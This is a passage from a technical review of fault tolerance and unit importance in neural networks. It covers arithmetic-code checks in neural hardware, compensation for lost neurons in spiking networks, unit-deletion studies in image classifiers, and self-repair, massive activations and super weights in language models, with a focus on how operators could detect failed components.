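If a network can't be relied on to tolerate faults, its hardware can check each neuron while the network runs. The obvious method is to build every neuron twice and compare the results, but this takes a lot of extra circuitry. In *Concurrent diagnosis in digital implementations of neural networks*, Demidenko and Piuri (2002) designed a system based on arithmetic codes that needs less.

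One such code multiplies stored numbers by a constant, such as 3. Suppose a neuron has weights of 2 and 5 and inputs of 4 and 1, so the correct sum is 13. The hardware stores the weights as 6 and 15, so the sum becomes 39. Dividing by 3 gives 13 with no remainder, so the check passes. If a fault flips the bit worth 4 in the binary form of 39, the sum becomes 35, which leaves a remainder of 2, and the neuron signals an error. The check detects any single flipped bit in the sum because the flip changes the sum by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 3.

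A fault in a stored weight can go unnoticed for a while. If the stored 6 becomes 7, the sum is 43, which is not divisible by 3, so the check detects the fault. But if the first input is 3 instead of 4, the faulty sum is 36, which is divisible by 3, so the neuron computes 12 instead of 11 and the check misses the fault. Demidenko and Piuri also describe residue codes, which leave each number as it is and store its remainder alongside it. These need slightly more circuitry but avoid calculating with longer numbers.

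The system then locates the fault. Each neuron produces an error bit, which is 1 if its check fails. A circuit compresses the error bits in each layer into a short word called a signature. The signature is all zeros if every check passes, and otherwise it identifies the neuron that failed. In one example, four bits are enough for a layer of ten neurons. Errors can travel forward and make checks fail in later layers, so the system reports the first layer, counting from the input, with a non-zero signature. If the chip has spare neurons, it can then replace the faulty one.

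This scheme assumes one faulty neuron at a time. If two neurons in a layer fail, their combined signatures may point to a third, healthy neuron. The paper estimates the extra circuitry and delay but reports no measured detection rate.

These checks are unusually powerful single-unit monitors because they can detect a wrong value well within the unit's normal range without having the correct value for comparison. But they test only the arithmetic, so they can't detect a behavioural failure. Demidenko and Piuri explicitly exclude errors from imperfect learning, which they regard as a natural part of how a network behaves.

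### Spiking networks that compensate

In the networks described so far, the surviving units don't make up for a dead one unless someone retrains them. *Optimal compensation for neuron loss* (Barrett, Denève and Machens, 2016) models networks in which the surviving neurons compensate for a dead one immediately, without any change to their connections. The model uses spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses as biological neurons do.

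In the simplest example, two neurons represent a signal of 300 by each firing 150 times a second, and the readout is the sum of their rates. If one neuron dies, the readout falls to 150 unless the other doubles its rate.

When one of the two neurons dies, the other compensates because of how they are connected. Each neuron receives the signal as excitation and the current readout as inhibition, so its voltage tracks how far the readout falls short of the signal. It fires only when a spike would reduce the squared error. If a spike adds 1 to the readout, it changes a shortfall of $s$ to $s-1$, which reduces the squared error whenever $s$ is greater than 1/2. While both neurons are alive, they take turns correcting the shortfall. After one dies, the other must correct it every time, so it fires twice as often.

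The same mechanism works in larger networks. In a simulation with 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory neurons, Barrett and colleagues silenced three quarters of the excitatory neurons, and then three quarters of the inhibitory ones as well. The readout stayed accurate throughout.

This compensation can mislead a single-unit monitor that has learned each neuron's normal firing rate. If 100 neurons contribute equally and 75 die, each survivor has to fire four times as often. The monitor would correctly flag the 75 dead neurons, but also the 25 healthy ones, even though the network still works. If only one neuron dies, each survivor fires about 1% faster, which is probably too small a change to notice in any of them. The total firing rate stays the same in both cases, so monitoring only the total would miss both failures.

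### Where compensation fails

Compensation has limits, because a neuron can't fire at a negative rate or arbitrarily fast. Barrett and colleagues call the point where compensation fails the recovery boundary. In a network of 32 neurons that represented two signals, removing a quarter of the neurons did no harm. When they removed half, including every neuron that could push the readout of the first signal below zero, the network could no longer represent negative values of that signal, though the second signal was largely unaffected. When they removed neurons at random, the network tolerated losses of 70–80%, but only 40–50% if firing rates were capped at 80 spikes a second. A rise in the surviving neurons' rates towards their maximum is therefore a useful early warning while the readout is still accurate.

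A network with no redundancy shows the opposite pattern. In a model of the cells that crickets and cockroaches use to sense wind direction, four neurons divide the possible directions between them. If one dies, the model predicts a large error for wind from its direction and no change in the firing rates of the other three. Earlier experiments on cockroaches had found no significant change in the survivors. The firing rates of healthy neurons are therefore not enough to tell whether a network has failed, because they can change a lot while it works perfectly or stay the same when it has lost part of its function.

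The voltages are more informative. While the network is compensating, the excitation and inhibition reaching each neuron nearly cancel. A neuron can remove excess excitation by firing, but it cannot remove excess inhibition. In the 32-neuron simulation, the balance between excitation and inhibition broke down in the neurons Barrett and colleagues examined at the moment the first signal went negative and the readout failed.

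An alarm on one neuron's voltage can detect a failure of the whole network because the network feeds the combined readout back to that neuron. But each neuron is sensitive only to errors in the signals it helps represent. A neuron that contributes to only one signal would not respond when another fails, so a complete monitor must include several neurons.

### Evidence for the spiking model

Barrett and colleagues compared their model with existing animal experiments. When researchers used a drug to silence cells in the visual cortex of cats, many nearby cells responded more to the directions that the silenced cells had preferred, as the model predicts. Some cells responded less, which a 500-neuron version of the model reproduced but the original 288-neuron version did not. In goldfish, silencing the neurons on one side of an eye-control system impaired eye positions on that side but not the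 other, which fits the idea of a recovery boundary.

This evidence is suggestive, but the experiments were not designed to test the theory. In the cat experiments, the drugs also acted too slowly to rule out changes in the connections between neurons. Barrett and colleagues propose silencing neurons with light or destroying them to test whether compensation is as fast as they predict.

Later work tested the mechanism in artificial networks. *Supervised training of spiking neural networks for robust deployment* (2021) reports that trained spiking networks with fast balancing feedback compensated well when some of their neurons fell silent. Without the feedback, similar damage made them perform worse. This supports the claim that the feedback compensates for the lost neurons, but it doesn't show that brains work this way.

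Calaim, Dehmelt and colleagues extended the theory in *The geometry of robustness in spiking neural networks* (2022). They picture the readout error as a point inside a box, with each neuron as one wall. When the point reaches a wall, that neuron fires and pushes it back. In a network of four independent neurons with two signals, the death of one neuron leaves one side of the box open. With 21 neurons, the neighbouring walls almost completely close the gap.

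A network's ability to keep working depends less on its number of neurons than on whether they coordinate. Calaim and colleagues show that a spiking network starting with 10 neurons kept producing its output as disturbances accumulated. A conventional network of 1,000 units, trained to produce a similar output, deteriorated quickly.

Their model also predicts that faults which make a neuron more active are more harmful than faults which silence it. Inhibiting a neuron moves its wall outwards, and the neighbouring walls still contain the error. Exciting a neuron moves its wall inwards, so it fires when no correction is needed, and the other walls can't prevent this. If the box becomes narrow enough, a spike can push the point past the opposite wall and make the neurons there fire too. Even a small disturbance to one neuron in a large network can have a noticeable effect. As with crashed and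 Byzantine neurons, sending too much can do more damage than sending nothing, so a monitor for such a network should treat an overactive neuron as more urgent than a silent one.

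## Image classifiers with single units deleted

Piuri's networks distinguished only six classes, while larger image classifiers distinguish up to 1,000. Some units in these larger classifiers respond mainly to one kind of picture, such as pictures of beds. Such units seem natural ones to monitor. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups deleted or suppressed them to test whether the network depends on them, and at first their results seemed to contradict each other.

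### Class selectivity

Most of these classifiers are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the picture and records the filter's response at each position, which gives a grid of numbers called a feature map. Researchers in this dispute treat each feature map as one unit and average its activation over all positions.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, measured how strongly a unit prefers one class with an index adapted from neuroscience:

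$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_\text{max} - \mu_{-\text{max}}}{\mu_\text{max} + \mu_{-\text{max}}}.$$

Here $\mu_\text{max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\text{max}}$ is its average over all the other classes. A unit that averages 6 on cats and 2 on the other classes has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. Selectivity is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

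A unit with a high selectivity index can still be a poor detector, because the index compares average activations. A unit that is active on 1% of cat pictures and silent on everything else has a selectivity of 1, but an alarm based on it misses 99% of cat pictures and has an AUROC of 0.505. Morcos and colleagues point out that a unit with a little information about every class has a low index. They therefore repeated their tests with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class, and got similar results.

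### Selective units that the network could lose

Morcos and colleagues tested three kinds of image classifier: a small fully connected network for handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network for tiny colour pictures in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network for photographs (ImageNet). They deleted a unit by holding its activation at 0 for every picture. In their CIFAR-10 networks, holding it at its average did more damage, even though setting activations to 0 is the method usually suspected of causing artificial damage.

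Each unit's selectivity was compared with the harm done by deleting it, measured on test pictures, using Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). The correlation was 0.095 for the digit network, so selectivity was almost useless for predicting importance. For the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, meaning that more selective units tended to matter less. In the ImageNet network, deleting highly selective units was no more harmful than deleting others. Morcos and Barrett (2018) summarized this for a general audience in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, writing that "cat neurons" are no more important than neurons with confusing responses.

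Some units mattered more than others, but selectivity was a poor way to find them. The negative correlation on CIFAR-10 came mostly from the early layers. In later layers, where units are more selective, selectivity did not correlate with importance.

### Memorising networks are easier to break

The same team used deletion to study generalisation, a network's ability to handle pictures it hasn't seen. They shuffled some of the labels in the training data, so that a network could learn those pictures only by memorising them. They deleted units in random order and tracked accuracy on the training pictures. Networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than networks trained on true labels.

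Networks trained on correct labels showed the same pattern, though less strongly. Of 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same design, the five that generalised best tolerated deletions better than the five that generalised worst. Across 192 networks trained with various settings, tolerance of deletion had a Spearman correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images. An engineer could therefore use deletion to spot a badly trained network without held-out test data, although Morcos and colleagues caution that they have shown this only on simple datasets.

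Tolerating a few deletions is weak evidence that a network can withstand larger losses. Dropout is a training method that switches off a random share of units at each step. Networks that memorised shuffled labels while training with 10–30% dropout could lose about that share of their units, but their performance fell quickly beyond that point. Morcos and colleagues suggest that such a network stores just enough copies of its information to survive dropout. If so, deleting one unit at a time would reveal no problem, even though the network has little protection against larger losses.

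### Damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, agreed that deleting a unit barely changes overall accuracy, but examined the effect on each class separately. They used the convolutional networks AlexNet and ResNet18, each trained on ImageNet and on Places, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

Deleting an AlexNet unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Deleting a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. In the last convolutional layer, deleting a single unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points for more than half of the units, but never lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

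These numbers are compatible because the average covers 365 classes, so a 23-point loss in one class lowers it by only 23/365, or about 0.06 points. A few classes also improve slightly when a unit is deleted, which offsets some of the loss.

Selectivity predicted this kind of damage much better. The more selective a unit was, the more its deletion hurt the worst-affected class, even though deleting selective units tended to do less harm overall. This makes sense if selective units contribute to fewer classes than general units do, but contribute more to each.

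Taking the worst of 365 classes for every unit could exaggerate the effect, since some class will do badly by chance. Zhou and colleagues checked for this by randomly rotating the layer's code and deleting the resulting directions, each of which is a weighted mixture of units. The worst-class losses were smaller than those from deleting real units, so picking the worst class doesn't fully explain the class-specific damage from real units.

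They also deleted units one at a time, choosing whichever unit's removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Five deletions lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and ten lowered it by more than 40. Deleting the same number of random units made almost no difference. This resembles the uneven network in the last section, except that here each class depends heavily on different units.

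In a much smaller network, deleting a single unit can lower even the average accuracy. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a digit classifier with only 30 hidden units, 20 of them in the first hidden layer. Deleting one of those 20 lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points and accuracy on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 by over 80 points. Deleting another lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, mostly through errors on the digit 1, and deleting a third lowered it by only 1.4. The unit that was easiest to interpret, the one for the digit 1, was far from the most important.

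### Finding a dead unit from its effects

An operator can detect a failed unit more reliably from per-class accuracy than from overall accuracy. Suppose the bed unit fails, and the operator retests the network on 200 new labelled photographs for each of the 365 classes. Over all 73,000 photographs, chance alone gives the measured accuracy a standard deviation of about 0.19 points, so a drop of 0.2 points is easy to miss. For one class with an accuracy near 50%, the standard deviation is about 3.5 points, so the 15-point drop for bedrooms is more than four standard deviations and the 23-point drop for youth hostels is more than six. An alarm set at four standard deviations would give a false alarm in only about 1% of full tests, even with 365 classes to check.

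If a direct check shows that a unit is dead, the operator could also use its past responses to suggest which answers to distrust. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's responses, which class its deletion would hurt most. On networks it hadn't seen, the classifier picked the right class out of 365 about 39% of the time. That is accurate enough to shortlist classes for retesting, but not to rule out the others.

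Training affects how concentrated the damage is. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, deleting a single unit there caused a much smaller loss of accuracy in the worst-affected class, though overall accuracy fell by 2 points. However, deleting a single unit in the preceding layer caused a larger loss than it had without dropout. Spreading information out in one layer can leave another more fragile, so an operator can't assume that the whole network is robust after testing one part of it.

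### Deleting many units together

Deleting units one at a time can miss redundant information, because the remaining units still supply it. Meyes and colleagues found redundant pairs of units in their digit classifier. For one pair, the network still recognised most pictures of the digit 6 after losing either unit alone, but misread more than half of those pictures after losing both.

In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) ranked neurons by mutual information with the class, or by an information-theoretic version of class selectivity. They then deleted neurons cumulatively from the top or bottom of the ranking. They averaged the results across 50 fully connected networks per setting for MNIST and for a similar dataset of clothing pictures, and 35 per setting for CIFAR-10.

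When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the neurons of a network together, their results agreed with those of Morcos and colleagues. Deleting the neurons with the least information about the class did more harm than deleting neurons at random. But most of these neurons were in the first layer, where they detected general features that the second layer needed. When each layer was ranked separately, the result reversed for networks with ReLU units, and deleting the informative neurons within a layer generally did more harm.

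This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. Six invented units show how it works.

| Layer | Unit | Selectivity | Accuracy lost when deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 0.1 | 5 points |
| First | B | 0.2 | 6 points |
| First | C | 0.3 | 7 points |
| Second | D | 0.6 | 1 point |
| Second | E | 0.7 | 2 points |
| Second | F | 0.8 | 3 points |

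Within each layer, deleting a more selective unit hurts performance more, so the Spearman correlation between selectivity and importance is 1. Across all six units it is −0.54, because the units in the second layer are more selective but deleting them hurts performance less.

Simpson's paradox probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement. Morcos and colleagues also checked each layer separately, and found either a negative relationship or none. Their convolutional networks used batch normalisation, a training method that keeps rescaling each unit's activations to a standard range. Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks trained that way, so the difference in training may be part of the explanation. Amjad and colleagues also tested only fully connected networks.

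Their CIFAR-10 networks show how redundant a layer can be. In the fourth hidden layer, which had 500 neurons, they had to delete about 250 of the most informative ones before the network could no longer classify images. Yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full performance. A fault in any one of the 250 would probably do no visible harm, however informative that neuron's activation was.

Amjad and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which units are informative only together. Suppose two units are each on half the time, and the picture shows a cat exactly when one is on and the other is off. Each unit alone has an AUROC of 0.5 for cats. No threshold on their sum separates cats from other pictures, because the sum is 1 for cats and 0 or 2 for everything else. A monitor has to check whether the two units differ, so even a population monitor can fail if it only takes a weighted sum.

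### Training a network to have less selective units

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, objected that deletion experiments remove a unit from a network that learned to work with it. Such experiments can't show whether a network needed selective units in the first place. They changed the training instead, so that it minimised

$$\text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI},$$

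where $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity of the network's units. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity, a positive one rewards it, and 0 gives ordinary training. They left out the output layer, whose units have to be selective.

Penalising selectivity improved one network, a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet). Its accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60% as average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22. Accuracy still matched that of ordinary training when selectivity had fallen to 0.12, and declined only with stronger penalties. A ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 could lose about 60% of its selectivity without losing accuracy, and losing about 95% lowered accuracy by roughly 2 points. Rewarding selectivity made every network worse, and a strong enough reward reduced the ResNet18's accuracy to about 25%.

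Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective weighted sums of units to check whether the penalty had only moved selectivity there from individual units, as rotating a code does. The penalty made these sums less selective too, but they remained more selective than individual units, and their selectivity hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. A population monitor near the output might therefore still detect the class clearly in a network whose single units no longer indicate it clearly.

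These results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues. A network trained without a bed unit may still be able to recognise bedrooms, but an ordinary network that has learned one depends on it to do so. Deletion is the more direct test for anyone monitoring an existing network, because it tests the units that network has. Leavitt and Morcos also judged their networks by overall accuracy, which can hide large losses in single classes.

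Later that year, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) proposed a stricter test of single units. If units that respond to curves are important, deleting them should lower accuracy on round objects, and deleting those that respond most strongly should lower it most. The experimenter should then delete the mixture of units that best detects curves and see whether accuracy falls further. Zhou and colleagues had compared single units only with random mixtures, which are a much weaker comparison.

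### Larger vision models

Many newer vision models are transformers, which split a picture into patches and process them together. Experiments on them support the view that strong activation is a poor sign of a neuron's importance. In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025), removing neurons chosen for their activation changed accuracy by between +0.16% and −2.80% in four comparisons. Removing neurons chosen jointly, as a path through the network, lowered it by 2.40% to 26.50%.

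The damage from deleting a group of units also varies widely with which units are deleted. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) traces connected groups of units that represent a concept. Deleting these groups from three vision transformers lowered accuracy by an average of 33.85 points, while deleting the same number of random units lowered it by 0.81 points.

A model can tolerate losing more units in some parts than in others. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports tests on models that respond to pictures with text. In one test, masking 20,000 of the 239,616 neurons in the part that processes the image caused a 31% drop in a score for how well the text matched pictures of dogs. Masking 70 of the 9,216 neurons in a small module that passes visual information to the language model had almost the same effect.

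These experiments agree with the results on cumulative deletion, but they are a weaker test of the claim about single classes because they removed groups of units. A repeat of Zhou and colleagues' class-by-class test on a current vision model is hard to find. It remains uncertain whether deleting one unit can still halve a class's accuracy in a model with hundreds of thousands of units.

Large models still contain selective units. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied neurons that respond similarly across separately trained models. They examined vision models of up to 5 billion parameters and language models of up to 30 billion. Larger models had more of these shared neurons, which were also more selective but made up a smaller fraction of all neurons. Their number grew roughly as the total number of neurons to the power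 of 0.5 to 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has only about four times as many shared ones. The other neurons became less selective as models grew.

Dravid and colleagues measured what neurons respond to and not the effect of removing them, so their results bear on what a unit's activity can reveal rather than on how much the network depends on it. In a language model, they used single neurons to pick out JavaScript from code in several programming languages. They scored each neuron with F1, which combines the share of its selections that were right with the share of the JavaScript it found. A perfect score is 1. A shared neuron scored 0.98. Another neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 from choosing at random, apparently because it responded to web code and similar languages too.

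## Language models with components removed

Deleting one unit from an image classifier can ruin its accuracy on a single class while barely changing its average accuracy. When a component of a language model is deleted, later components often change their outputs in ways that offset the loss, so the deletion may harm the final answer much less than the component's contribution would suggest. Spiking networks compensate through feedback, but a language model has no feedback within a single pass, so its compensation needs a different explanation.

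Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector, called the residual stream, for each one. Every layer reads the stream and adds its output to it. Attention layers, which consist of several attention heads, move information between tokens. Feed-forward layers consist of ordinary neurons and process each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A token with a higher logit is more probable.

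### Direct and total effect

Because the stream is a sum, each logit is roughly a sum of contributions from the individual components. The direct effect of deleting a component is the change in the logit when every other component's output stays fixed. The total effect is the change when the later components recompute their outputs from the altered stream. The difference between them measures compensation, which researchers call self-repair:

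$$\text{self-repair} = \text{total effect} - \text{direct effect}.$$

In this example, a model has to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The table gives invented numbers for how much each part of the model contributes to the logit for "Paris".

| Component | Intact model | Head A deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Head B, in a later layer | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| A late feed-forward layer | −1.0 | −0.4 |
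| Everything else | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Logit for "Paris" | 5.0 | 4.4 |

The direct effect is −2.0 and the total effect is −0.6, so the self-repair is −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4, or 70% of the loss. Head B supplies 0.8 of this by contributing more. The other 0.6 comes from the feed-forward layer, which normally lowers the logit for "Paris" and now lowers it less. If the other tokens' scores stay the same, the odds on "Paris" fall by a factor of 1.8, whereas without self-repair they would fall by a factor of 7.4.

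### Later layers that offset a deletion

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured both effects in a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output at a time, at the last token, with the same layer's output on a different prompt, a method called resample ablation. They then tracked the logit of the token the intact model had ranked first.

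McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since a deletion removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. In two detailed examples, deleting an attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more. The name "Hydra effect" comes from the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Late feed-forward layers normally reduced the logit of the leading token, which the researchers call erasure, but they reduced it less after the deletion. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

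The share of compensation that came from weaker erasure, rather than from another attention layer contributing more, changed with depth. Compensation was most regular for deletions at layer 23, where a straight line relating the layer's direct contribution to the compensation explained 92% of the variance. Nearly all of the compensation there came from weaker erasure.

Researchers who had earlier seen "backup" heads in GPT-2 Small suspected that dropout was responsible, since it trains a network to work with parts missing. But the DeepMind model that McGrath and colleagues studied had been trained without dropout. They suggest that training may occasionally break components, which would favor networks that can work without them, though they call this conjecture.

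### Normalisation and sparse neurons

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, deleted single attention heads rather than whole layers, and used ordinary text rather than factual prompts. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its own training data and repeated the measurements on models from several other families. Since a head usually matters on only a few tokens, they focused on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct contribution was largest.

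Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Deleting a head sometimes even raised the logit of the correct token. Heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also showed self-repair, although no attention or feed-forward layer comes after them.

Part of the explanation is LayerNorm, a step that divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before the model computes the logits. Deleting a head usually makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, and every remaining contribution grows. If $S$ is the size before the deletion and $S'$ the size after it, then

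$$\text{total effect} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,(\text{direct effect}),$$

provided no other component changes its output. Suppose the original logit is 15, the direct effect is −0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02 (invented numbers again). The total effect is then 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% change in size has hidden more than half of the loss.

How often deleting a head shrinks the residual stream depends on the method of deletion. For one head in Pythia-160M, the stream shrank on about 91% of tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across many layers and models, normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct contribution. They treat this as a rough guide because the percentages for individual tokens were so extreme that they capped them at 0 and 100.

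Researchers traced another part of self-repair to individual neurons that normally suppress the token the head promotes. When the head is removed, these neurons suppress that token less. A few neurons often accounted for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron in the last layer that compensated most restored at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of the cases examined. But different neurons compensated on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of tokens. An operator therefore can't rely on a single neuron chosen in advance to detect compensation.

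Rushing and Nanda also warn that some apparent self-repair may be an uninteresting side effect of pushing a model into states that no real input would produce.

### Counterweights that were there all along

When a component of a language model is removed, other components can make up for part of the loss, which is called self-repair. They may be backups that switch on when the component fails, or they may always counteract its output and do so less as that output weakens. An experiment that compares only the intact component with its complete removal can't distinguish these two mechanisms. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair mostly works in the second way, and that researchers mistook it for the first because deletion tests only one level of weakening.

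Ahmad and colleagues had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted, and kept only the pairs that the model judged correctly. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the margin between the right and wrong answers. They call these neurons the core.

Instead of deleting a core neuron, they set it to a series of chosen values. Let $a$ be its normal activation on a statement, $a'$ its activation on the partner, and $m$ the midpoint of the two. Setting the neuron to a value $v$ then gives a "dose" of

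$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, a dose of 0 removes the difference between true and false, and a dose of −1 gives the neuron its value for the opposite answer. Doses between −1 and 1 keep the neuron's value within the normal range for that pair.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a core neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner. Setting it to 5 is a dose of 0, which removes only the neuron's evidence. Zero ablation is a dose of −5, which pushes the neuron five times as far past neutral as the false statement does. Mean ablation sets the neuron to its average over the dataset. If that average is 5, the dose is 0 for this pair, but it is −2 for a pair with activations of 5.6 and 5.2, because 5 is outside that pair's range even though it is an ordinary value for the neuron.

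In GPT-2 Small, mean ablation gave a dose outside the normal range for 8% of prompt pairs on one attention head and 40% on another. Doses from mean ablation reached a size of 5.1 in the data.

With the dose under control, they could test the two explanations. They measured how much each of 81 later components, mostly neurons connected to words such as "true" or "wrong", contributed to the right answer at each dose. A component that switches on after a loss should stay flat and then rise. A component that responds in proportion should follow a straight line:

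$$\text{contribution} = b + \gamma\lambda.$$

The slope $\gamma$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components. Fifty-two of these 68 contributed more as the core's signal weakened, and Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights. The other 16 contributed less. One counterweight in Gemma-2-9B normally lowered the margin by 2.1, summed over a true and a false statement, but raised it by 1.1 when the core neurons had the values for the opposite answer. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each component's range. As Ahmad and colleagues note, this shows a smooth response, but other smooth curves might fit equally well.

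A similar test on GPT-2 Small used the name-completion task in which researchers had first found backup heads. Seven of the ten later heads followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

### Which claims about self-repair survive

None of these figures measures how much apparent repair comes from pushing components out of range. The evidence for counterweights comes from doses within the normal range, so self-repair doesn't depend on extreme values. Uncontrolled doses better explain why earlier measurements were so noisy. In resample ablation on a true-or-false task, for example, a replacement from a statement with the same answer barely changes the core, while one from a statement with the opposite answer reverses it.

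The basic observation holds: the output does change less than the direct effect predicts. In a check of 50 pairs in each of three models, the right answer still led on average after the core neurons were set to their values for the opposite answer, for both true and false statements. McGrath and colleagues' finding about erasure also holds, and looks more important than before. Their interpretation that other layers take over the lost function is weaker, because most of the components tested were already responding to the core before anyone disturbed it.

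Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the components they checked, whereas Rushing and Nanda put its effect at roughly 30% of a head's contribution. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because Ahmad and colleagues swapped activations instead of deleting them, and a swap does not necessarily shrink the residual stream. They accept that the effect is real for deletions.

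Their claim that self-repair has a single explanation goes beyond their evidence. They tested one true-or-false task and one small circuit, and chose most of the components because those components were connected to words about truth. They also acknowledge that they can't rule out components that become active only after another component is removed.

### Activations and weights that a model can't lose

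Language models do not compensate at all for some losses. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a few activations in the residual stream that are thousands of times larger than the rest. They count an activation as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. On a short sentence, one layer of LLaMA2-7B produced about 40,000 activations with a median size of about 0.2. At most four were massive, and the largest was around 2,000.

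Setting these four activations to zero at the layer where they first appear reduced the model's average score on five question-answering tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, about what guessing would achieve. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 5.47 to infinity on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Setting four activations of median size to zero did no harm.

Setting the massive activations to their averages also had almost no effect, with a score of 68.94% and perplexity unchanged at 5.47. These activations are real counterparts of the earlier example's unit that always shows 5. Sun and colleagues conclude that they work as biases, constants that the model adds whatever the input. Later layers direct most of their attention to the tokens that hold these activations. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), all other tokens receive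 nearly identical information from these positions, so it acts like a constant.

This role also helps explain why massive activations are rare. The model needs to store a constant in very few places, because the residual stream carries it through the later layers. The first token is a convenient place because every later token can attend to it. Full stops and line breaks are also convenient, and Sun and colleagues suggest this is because they have little meaning that storing a constant could overwrite.

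Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing one weight out of billions can raise perplexity a thousandfold and reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. This "super weight" is in an early feed-forward layer, where it helps produce a massive activation. Removing it shrinks that activation, and the model then puts most of its probability on common words such as "the".

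Finding such weights is harder than it first seemed. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that they are critical in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. But zeroing the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B did not harm them, even though Qwen's were larger than OLMo-1B's. These two models may still have critical weights that a search by size misses.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations arise at one layer, in models of different sizes and families, and then pass along the residual stream. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace the cause to one number among the inputs to one feed-forward layer. When that number is large enough (or small enough, in some models), the layer produces massive activations. The number's position is fixed for each model, so an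 operator would know which input to monitor.

It is less clear why training produces massive activations. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, found that these activations grow during training along with the model's resistance to small disturbances of its input. The researchers argue that large activations keep the model away from points where its behaviour changes abruptly. But the activations and the resistance may have separate causes, even though they rise together.

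### Choosing what to monitor

Self-repair weakens any alarm on the output. Suppose the logit for the right answer normally varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2. If losing Head A lowered the logit by 2.0, an alarm on a low logit would have an AUROC of 0.76. With self-repair, the logit drops by only 0.6 and the AUROC is 0.58. An operator who averages the logit over many prompts would need about 11 times as many prompts as without self-repair to detect the loss with the same confidence. An alarm on Head A itself avoids this problem because the compensation happens downstream of the head.

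The operator could also look for signs of compensation. Ahmad and colleagues compared the core neurons' output weights with the weights later components use to read the stream. The alignment between the two predicted which components would respond most strongly, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. The operator could use it to shortlist components to watch. However, it doesn't predict whether their contributions will rise or fall, and the operator must already know which component might fail.

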